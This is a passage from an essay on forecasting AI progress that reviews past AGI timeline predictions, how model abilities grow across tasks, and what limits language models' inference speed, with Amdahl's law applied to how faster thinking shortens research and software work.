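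Hanson's choice was reasonable because emulation was the easier route to forecast, though not necessarily the quickest. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, which takes money and hard work, from progress by insight, which takes new ideas. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, as when they schedule a video game's release. Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem of that kind. Armstrong and Sotala considered emulation one of the few routes to AI for which anyone had argued convincingly that grind would be enough.

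Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a more recent guess in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected a large collection of separate services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. Many writers on AI risk had pictured a single agent with goals of its own.

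Drexler was partly right. Companies sell AI as a service, and most requests are limited jobs that end when the answer arrives. Software also passes work between models in much the way he described. But translation and circuit design are now usually done by the same model with different instructions, and that model can also run as an agent for days. Customers can therefore turn a limited service into something closer to a general agent by changing the software around it.

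None of these forecasters expected the first widely useful general system to come from training a network to predict the next piece of text. Turing came closer than most later guesses when he suggested that engineers teach a machine instead of programming an adult mind by hand. But he imagined a teacher giving lessons to something like a child, while language models are first trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes.

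### The record on dates

Armstrong and Sotala also examined forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a usable date. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates were spread over more than a century and showed no sign of converging. Over a third fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast, which is soon enough to matter but late enough that forecasters would not soon have to answer for a mistake.

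Of 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their expected death. This does not support the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had instead used a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, although their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats the original finding.

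When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by profession, 54% of those from people working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. People who choose to work on general AI probably tend to be optimistic about it already, so the difference does not show that they know more. A long record of failed forecasts also does not mean that the next one is wrong. A 2012 forecast that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away gave a range of 2027 to 2037, which many researchers now find plausible.

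Researchers in newer surveys give probabilities, but their answers still depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

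*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its expert panel in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record on other questions, gave 2047.

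The same panel has been too cautious about some nearer events. In an earlier round, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, as the institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

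Other forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, two decades before the expert panel's date for AGI. Forecasting next year's test scores mostly means extending a trend for a known kind of system, which gives little practice at judging whether that kind of system will be enough for AGI.

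### Sudden or gradual progress across tasks

Uneven ability makes it harder to predict what the next model will be good at. Progress could come in jumps, with models going from near-certain failure to near-certain success on a few tasks at a time, or models could improve a little at almost everything. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call the first pattern crashing waves and the second rising tides.

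The MIT researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work tasks. They kept those where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote 12,078 specific examples covering 6,648 of them. Five of 41 models attempted each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the job would take a person. A score of 7 meant that the answer was only just good enough for a manager to use without editing.

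On average, 60% of answers met this standard, and 27% got a 9, meaning better than an average worker's. To see how success depended on length, the researchers fitted a curve like METR's:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

Here T is the time a person needs, α sets the general level of success, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues estimated β at −0.27, but got −1.08 when they fitted the same curve to METR's data. If models complete one task 60% of the time and a second task takes people a hundred times as long, the MIT slope predicts 47% success on the second task, while METR's slope predicts 15%.

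The flatter curve is evidence for a rising tide. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%, and performance on short and long tasks improved at a similar pace. If the trend continued, leading models would meet the minimum standard on 88% to 97% of attempts by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

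They also found that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is faster than METR's trend, but it is weaker evidence of progress because the curve is so flat that a model needs only about two extra percentage points of success to double the length. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length never exceeded about five minutes in the period they studied. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

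Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their results differ from METR's. Removing METR's shortest tasks only changed its slope to −0.99. Errors in workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers.

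The form of the answers may be the main reason. Models had to reply in no more than 700 words, even to tasks that take people days, and the prompt contained all the information they needed. A reader may accept a sensible-looking short answer to a long task, whereas a program with one serious mistake fails METR's tests. Subject matter can't be the main reason, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in the MIT data was also only −0.29. The MIT study is good evidence about short written answers but much weaker evidence about long projects.

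A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. If a thousand tasks went from certain failure to certain success, one each day, the average would rise steadily for almost three years, but a person whose job was one of those tasks would see it change overnight. GPT-5 always passed some of METR's tasks and always failed others of similar length, which suggests that this happens at least some of the time. The MIT results make it easier to predict how well models will do across a large economy than how they will affect a particular worker.

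### The space of possible minds

In a 1984 paper, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers explore "the space of possible minds". He rejected a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. People, octopuses and machines differ in many separate abilities and in how those abilities fit together, so a mind can resemble ours in some respects but not others. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, took up the idea in his 2016 essay *Conscious exotica*. He placed animals and imagined machines on a chart with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other, which leaves room for beings that are conscious but very unlike us.

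Engineers start from methods that already work and materials they already have, and the most plentiful material is human writing. Because they don't choose designs at random, the small share of possible minds that are human doesn't show how likely engineers are to build a human-like one. People often overlook this when they conclude that a machine mind would almost certainly be alien.

The main argument for expecting machines with something like human minds is that language models are trained on human writing. To predict what people write, a model has to learn their concepts, their arguments and many of their mistakes. Some of the evidence fits this argument. Early language models gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, AI agents respond to nudges, and GPT-4.5 could pass for a person. Nothing about training only on chess positions or protein structures would lead a system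 to behave in these ways.

However, predicting people's words doesn't require thinking as they do. Centaur predicts human choices well, yet it can repeat 256 digits, far more than most people can. A language model also learns from millions of writers who disagree, so it can imitate a nurse or a pirate on request without being much like either. Human text therefore probably shapes what models say more than how they work.

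Later training can make a system less human-like. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go from the games of strong human players, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It rediscovered many standard human sequences, later replaced some of them with others it had found, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves but worse at winning.

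Reasoning models have gone through a milder version of the same change, because part of their training rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to human text. When DeepSeek trained a model this way without first showing it worked examples, the model began to mix languages in its written reasoning. The company later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier for people to read but made the model's results slightly worse.

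## What it means to think faster

People usually expect machine intelligence, whatever its form, to be faster than their own. Models already write far faster than anyone can type, but speed can also mean how soon a model solves a problem, which may matter more to someone waiting for the solution.

### Speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly more intelligent.

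If a mathematical problem would take one good mathematician thirty years, the same mathematician running a thousand times faster would finish in eleven days. A thousand mathematicians at normal speed might save little time if each step depends on the one before. A much cleverer mathematician might notice in an afternoon that the answer follows from a known theorem. Bostrom thought that any of these three kinds of intelligence could eventually build the other two, so the distinction matters most in the short run.

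Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. Milan quotes the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup. To a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, the cup would take several hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

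Most of these figures are about right. Eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years. But a cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, and ten thousand times that is only an hour and a quarter, so the fast mind might not have time for the nap.

### The dispute about clock speed

These examples show what a large speed-up would be like, but they don't show that one is likely. The usual argument that it is likely compares the speeds of neurons and processors. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 hertz, or 200 events a second, and the rate of a modern processor at about 2 gigahertz, which is ten million times higher.

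Bostrom pointed out that because neurons are slow, anything a brain does in under a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel. Electronic hardware could in principle run much longer sequences in the same time, but Bostrom did not conclude from this that a machine would think ten million times faster.

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objects that a single tick of a processor's clock does almost no useful thinking. Erdil's example is Nvidia's A100, a GPU, which is the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Its clock runs at 1.41 gigahertz. A language model mostly does matrix multiplications, which combine a layer's input with its parameters. Even the smallest of these takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes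 at least 100 microseconds. A typical model might have 100 layers with two multiplications in each, one after the other:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

The model can write 50 tokens a second at 20 milliseconds per forward pass. A neuron at its peak rate could fire four times during one pass.

Erdil also compares how much calculation brains and GPUs do. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as an H100, the GPU that succeeded the A100. The brain uses 20 watts, while the H100 uses 700. If a forward pass needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations, that much calculation could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could do far more work in parallel.

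The objection to clock speed is convincing, but the comparison of operations is weaker. One commenter replied that a chip's figure counts calculations a user can get out of it, whereas the brain's figure is a guess at how much calculation it would take to imitate what happens inside the brain. Someone doing long division on paper completes less than one useful operation a second. A different process might get the same results as a brain with much less work, so the 10¹⁵ figure is weak evidence of how fast a machine could think.

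The same commenter pointed out that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a developer writes. Erdil replied that this ignores quality. By the same reasoning, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also wrote faster than GPT-4, but GPT-4 was the better choice for solving a hard problem quickly.

Another commenter suggested comparing times only on tasks that both a person and a machine can do. The speed ratio is then the time a person needs for a task divided by the time a machine needs to do it equally well. The commenter thought language models were 10 to 100 times faster by this measure. In Wang and colleagues' study of freelancers and agents, the agents took 88% less time on tasks that both completed, a ratio of about 8.5.

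The speed ratio avoids the calculator problem because a calculator can't write an essay and so has no ratio for that task. The ratio can also fall below one, which means the machine is slower than a person. Erdil gives the example of chess in 1997, when Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match the world champion. Erdil thinks a program on an ordinary computer could have played as well, but only by taking vastly more time for each move than a person needed.

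In the same debate, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that a future machine with a separate multiplier for every parameter could run a model a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion parameters, that would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100 contains. Erdil replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole chip could not share a clock faster than about 300 kilohertz.

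The engineer would therefore divide the work among thousands of chips with their own clocks, but passing signals between them would still delay every token. Even the engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because the same silicon would earn more by serving many users slowly.

### Five measures of speed

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | Ticks of a chip's clock | 1.41 billion a second on an A100 |
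| Steps per second | Operations that have to follow one another | 10,000 matrix multiplications a second in Erdil's calculation |
| Tokens per second | Tokens added to one piece of text | 50 in the same calculation |
| Time to solution | Time from receiving a task to producing an acceptable result | Two hours to repair a program |
| Number of copies | Lines of work running at once | A thousand contracts, each with its own copy of the model |

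Improving one measure of speed may not improve the others. A chip with a faster clock will hardly produce more tokens if it spends most of its time waiting for data. Running more copies of a model can get more contracts read in an hour, but no single contract gets finished sooner.

A higher token speed also doesn't guarantee a shorter time to solution, because models differ in how much they write. Suppose one model writes 60,000 tokens on a problem at 100 tokens a second, and another writes 20,000 at 50 a second. The second model finishes in under seven minutes, while the first takes ten. Developers can therefore make a model quicker by making it less wordy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

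### What limits token speed

Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* divides the time for a forward pass into four parts: arithmetic, memory reads, data transfer between chips, and the fixed delay in starting each operation. Arithmetic is seldom the main limit on how quickly a provider can answer one user.

On an ordinary GPU, the parameters sit in memory outside the processor. For every token, the processor has to read all the parameters that the token needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory and can read 3.3 terabytes a second:

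80 gigabytes ÷ 3,300 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.024 seconds

If a model filled the chip's memory and needed every parameter for every token, it could write at most about 42 tokens a second for each user. The chip can apply each parameter to many users' texts before fetching the next one, so providers process requests in batches. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down each user's answer.

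Splitting a model across several chips speeds it up because each chip reads only its share of the model. Eight H100s could read 80 gigabytes in 3 milliseconds. But the chips have to combine their results at every layer, and Epoch AI gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds for one common way of doing this, even if the chips exchange only a single byte. If a model has 100 layers and needs two exchanges in each, the delays add up to 6 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to about 167 tokens a second however many chips the provider adds.

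Without these delays, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token, a result that Epoch AI credits to the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. At that rate, hardware that runs 125 copies of a model could instead run one copy 25 times as fast, though it would produce only a fifth as much text in total. The delays limit how much speed a provider can gain by running fewer copies.

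Epoch AI's model also gives two rules of thumb. An AI with four times as many parameters runs at about half the speed, and memory that is eight times as fast only doubles the speed.

One way around the problem is to put the memory on the same chip as the processor. The chip company Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into many. Cerebras (2026) says its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 small processors, with a combined reading speed of 21 petabytes a second. That is more than 6,000 times as fast as the H100. The WSE-3 could read its entire memory in about two microseconds.

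A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer a group of layers and passes the intermediate result from one wafer to the next. This needs far less communication than splitting every layer across many GPUs. Reading memory is then no longer the main limit on speed. Even if a model occupied twenty wafers, reading all their memory in turn would take about 42 microseconds, while generating each token at 750 tokens a second takes about 1,330 microseconds.

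Speculative decoding produces more tokens from each reading of the memory. A small, quick model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, which is possible because a model can process existing text all at once, as it does with a prompt. The large model keeps the predictions that come before the first one it rejects, and the small model then predicts the next few tokens from there. The predictions are often right because much of any text is predictable. After "on the other", for example, the next word is very likely to be "hand". Epoch AI finds that speculative decoding can double the speed without raising the cost or making the answers worse.

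Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them on each pass, anywhere in the text, instead of writing one token at a time. Ten passes might produce a whole paragraph. The programmer Simon Willison, who has tested many fast models on his blog, got 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds from Google's DiffusionGemma in June 2026.

Much higher speeds may be possible. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay by the writer Gwern, starts from a programming task that a model on Cerebras hardware completed in 1.5 seconds. It lists ways to reduce the time, such as shorter reasoning, a larger vocabulary so that each token covers more text, smaller models, and chips with the parameters built into their circuits. Gwern would not be surprised if together these cut the time to about 10 milliseconds. The estimate assumes that the improvements work well together and that the smaller,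 compressed model can still do the task. Nobody has shown this, but the physics of electronics does not limit machines to human speed.

### The fastest services

In August 2026, OpenAI offered a small group of customers a service called Ultrafast, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. Dividing 750 by 14 gives about 54 tokens a second for the standard service, though both figures are maximums. According to Cerebras, Ultrafast has the same parameters, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard version.

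Since then, OpenAI has also provided this kind of speed on GPUs. On 1 October, Harris (2026) announced in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Astra could run up to eight times faster than its standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI had used its own models to improve the software that runs on these chips. By early December, OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* listed Ultrafast for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Erdil's 50 tokens a second fairly described efficient GPU use in 2024, but it was never a limit on language models in general.

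Smaller models are faster still. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of a programming model, passed 1,200 tokens a second in February 2026. The same month, the start-up Taalas reached 17,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by building a chip just for that model and storing its parameters at low precision.

Willison tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Codex-Spark was much quicker than the full GPT-5.3 Codex, but it drew an orange duck that had merged with the bicycle, while the full model drew a recognisable pelican on a bicycle.

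### Comparing a model's speed with human thought

People speak at about 150 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, a model that generates 54 tokens a second writes about 2,400 words a minute, or 16 times as fast as people speak. At 750 tokens a second, a model writes 33,750 words a minute, or 225 times as fast.

Neither number measures speed of thought. If they did, the small Llama model on the Taalas chip would think about 5,000 times as fast as a person and 23 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. People also think without speaking, and a model may write a thousand tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person reaches at a glance. Ultrafast's 14-fold gain is easier to interpret because the same model does the same kind of reasoning in less time, as a fast emulation would.

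An alternative is to compare a model's speed with that of inner speech. In a 2023 forecast of language models in 2030, Steinhardt took 380 words a minute as the rate of human thinking, which was about GPT-4's speed at the time. His median forecast was that models would be five times as fast as people, and his 25th and 75th percentiles were 0.5 and 20 times. He also thought developers could reach 125 times human speed by running fewer copies in parallel.

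The standard GPT-5.6 Sol was already about 6 times as fast as a person in 2026 by Steinhardt's measure, and Ultrafast was about 89 times as fast. The standard service had passed his median forecast four years early, and Ultrafast, a commercial service, was close to the speed he thought possible with special arrangements. He had expected demand for more speed to weaken at around five times human speed. It didn't, partly because models now work as agents and people no longer read most of what they write.

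However, the study of inner speech that gave the 380 figure also gave one more than ten times higher. People seem to think in fragments, and if they expanded these into full sentences, the rate would be about 4,200 words a minute. If all the words in those sentences count as thought, Ultrafast is only 8 times as fast as a person, and the standard service is slower than a person.

The difficulty remains if we measure information instead of words. In a 2024 paper, the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A skilled typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Memory contests and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gave similar figures. The senses,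 by contrast, take in something like a billion bits a second.

By the same method, a model that writes 750 tokens a second produces about 2,800 bits a second, or 280 times as much as the typist. But this only repeats the typing comparison in different units, because the method counts the choices in the output and not the work behind them. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves produces five bits, or 0.004 bits a second. That rate is 2,500 times lower than the typist's, but nobody would say the player was thinking 2,500 times more slowly.

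The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the figure of 10 bits a second leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone carrying a full cup across a room constantly makes small adjustments to many muscles without thinking. If these adjustments count, the brain processes much more than 10 bits a second. The estimate may still be reasonable for deliberate choices, but not for everything the brain does.

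The speed ratio avoids these problems because it compares only finished tasks, but it varies with the task and with how the model works. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, found that GPT-5.5 without written reasoning solved half of the tasks that take people about three minutes. The length of task that models can handle this way has been doubling about once a year, though the error bars are wide.

If a model correctly completed a three-minute task in one second, without written reasoning, its speed ratio on that task would be 180. But models can do only short tasks this way. METR's time horizons, for models that can write out their reasoning and use tools, have reached about a working week and are growing much faster than the horizons without written reasoning. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models do their longest work by writing a great deal,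 which takes time.

### The price of speed

Customers can now pay more to run a model faster. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast at six times the price. Willison noted that a million output tokens cost $150 instead of $25, apart from a short introductory discount.

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens in an hour, leaving aside what it reads and the time its tools take. At the normal price, the work costs $5. In fast mode it costs $30 and takes 24 minutes. The customer pays an extra $25 to save 36 minutes, or about $42 for each hour saved. This may be a good deal if an engineer is waiting for the result, but it is a waste of money if the agent is working overnight.

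Other companies have charged less for a similar gain:

| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price per token compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Turbo, August 2025 | 4 times | 2 times at launch, then 4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast mode, 2026 | Up to 2.5 times | 2 times |

The GPT-5.6 speed comes from OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* and the price from its *Fast mode* guide. Kimi K2 Turbo's launch price happened to match the rule that four times the speed costs twice as much per token. By that rule, a speed-up of 2.5 times would raise the cost by only about 60%. Anthropic charged far more than that, but prices also depend on hardware scarcity, what customers will pay and how much delays between chips already limit the system.

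OpenAI's standard price for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra is $40, according to its *Flagship models* price list. Ultrafast service costs three times as much until the end of February 2027 and six times as much after that. Customers who can wait up to eight hours get 40% off eligible requests. From March, the same million tokens will therefore cost from $24 to $240, depending on how soon the customer needs them.

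Hanson described an economy that works this way in *The Age of Em*. He expected a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed, so one day outside would feel like almost three years to it. Emulations would pay for their own hardware and choose a speed to suit their work. Managers would often run faster than their subordinates so that they could coordinate more of them, and an emulation that controlled a machine would match its speed to the machine. Emulations could retire to a very slow speed, where staying alive would cost almost nothing.

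In Hanson's account, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. An emulation at a thousand times human speed costs about a thousand times as much per day as one at human speed, but it does a thousand times as much thinking, so each hour of thought costs about the same. This is possible because a brain does so much in parallel. A slow emulation might use one processor to simulate many neurons in turn, and a faster one could divide those neurons among more processors.

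Above some speed, signals between the processors would take too long to arrive, and each hour of thought would start to cost more. Language models have already reached that point. Generating tokens faster costs providers more per token, because they serve fewer users at once and the chips spend more of their time waiting for one another.

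## What faster thinking achieves in practice

A customer who pays for faster tokens usually wants a job finished sooner. But an agent also has to wait for its tools, and a colleague may need to approve its work. How much time the customer saves depends on how much of the job's time the agent spends thinking.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies whenever one part of a job gets faster. Suppose a job takes time T, and a share p of that time is thinking. The other steps take (1 − p)T. If thinking becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, the job now takes

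(1 − p)T + pT/k

Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
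| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If thinking takes up half the time a job requires, a model that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the job only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times faster.

The law also works backwards, from a measured speed-up to the share of thinking. In July 2026, Cerebras gave GPT-5.6 Sol the office tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, at standard speed and in Ultrafast mode. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast with no loss of quality. The tokens themselves came up to 14 times as fast, so

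1/5.6 = (1 − p) + p/14, which gives p ≈ 0.88

The overall speedup then cannot exceed about 8.7 times, however fast the model becomes. In a task that used to take an hour, writing tokens would account for about 53 minutes, and everything else, such as opening files and running tools, would take seven. Ultrafast cuts the 53 minutes to under four but leaves the seven unchanged, so most of the remaining time is spent waiting for those other steps.

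OpenAI's figure of 14 is a peak, and the average was probably lower. If tokens came only ten times as fast during the test, p would be 0.91 and the ceiling about 11.5. Cerebras, which sells the chips, ran the test itself. Its other test, on 2,500 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, is less useful here because it compared two different models, which may write very different amounts on the same question. Ultrafast took about 11 hours and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 78.

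The GDPval test timed the model only until it delivered its work. If somebody then spends an hour checking the result of a one-hour task, the whole process drops from two hours to about 71 minutes, making it only 1.7 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but people often change how they work when a step gets quicker. Researchers at OpenAI commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into one working day. Shorter waits can also help a person stay with one problem. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er used to wait a couple of minutes for a task, and now gets the result before having time to switch to something else. Such gains could matter more than the minutes saved, but so far the evidence for them comes from companies that sell the service.

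### The steps that stay slow

Experiments on living things are among the slowest steps in research. Mice age at the same rate however quickly a researcher analyses the data, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years.

Experiments on computers are quicker, but they compete for chips. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a researcher who has ideas ten times as fast will want ten times as many test runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles to very fast progress, even after AI has taken over the research. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models could take months.

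Many jobs also wait for somebody else's decision. A model can draft a planning application in a minute, but the council may not meet until next month. Faster drafting may even lengthen the queue, because applicants can send more applications to the same number of council members. Physical processes also take time. Builders commonly test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, and faster design work doesn't make it harden any sooner.

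Checking can take longer when AI does more of the work, as it did for the freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI in Wang and colleagues' study. Checking is quick only when a machine can do it, as with a proof in a formal language or a program with good tests.

### Whether intelligence can get around the delays

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks about the marginal return to intelligence. In economics, a marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of something, such as land or labour. Amodei lists several things that can limit the return to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He rejects both the idea that a very intelligent machine would transform the world within days and the idea that these limits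 make extra intelligence nearly worthless.

Amodei expects the limits to slow progress considerably at first. He thinks greater intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around most of them, though not the laws of physics. A biologist who can't make mice age faster may find a test that works on cells in a dish. Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and small effects take a long trial to detect. Halving the size of an effect usually quadruples the number of patients needed. When the effect is large, a few months can be enough. In the 2020 trial of Pfizer's Covid vaccine, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group. Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

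By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if intelligence can remove at least 90% of the time research now takes, and the history of drug research gives some reason for doubt. Between 1950 and 2010, reading DNA became vastly cheaper and chemists learned to screen far more molecules. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years. The early steps got faster, but most of the drugs still failed in human trials. Amodei could answer that the new tools produced more candidates without improving anyone's judgement about which would work, and that greater intelligence should improve that judgement. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it on close to the scale he predicts.

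The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will be slow. They distinguish between inventing a method, making products from it, and the long process in which people and organisations learn to use them. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged whole factories around small motors for separate machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in the same way, especially where mistakes are dangerous and users demand proof of safety. Models could improve very quickly while hospitals and courts changed slowly.

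One reply is that companies can adopt AI without building new factories. It reaches users over the internet, and an agent can write much of the software that connects it to a company's systems. Faster thinking can also have large effects before it spreads widely. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for a hospital than for an AI company. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients before it changes how it treats anyone, and a mistake can kill a patient.

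### Faster coding and finished software

Programmers took up AI early, so their work shows what happens when one step of a job speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes were not mostly worthless. But pull requests vary in size, and developers told to double their output have a reason to submit smaller ones.

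According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as often, Amdahl's law implies that coding was only about 36% of the work of getting a release out. Even instant coding would then raise releases by less than 60%. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the largest effect they found and more activity isn't quite the same as faster work. But it fits what programmers do, since they also have to decide what to build, agree on it with colleagues and find out whether anyone wants it.

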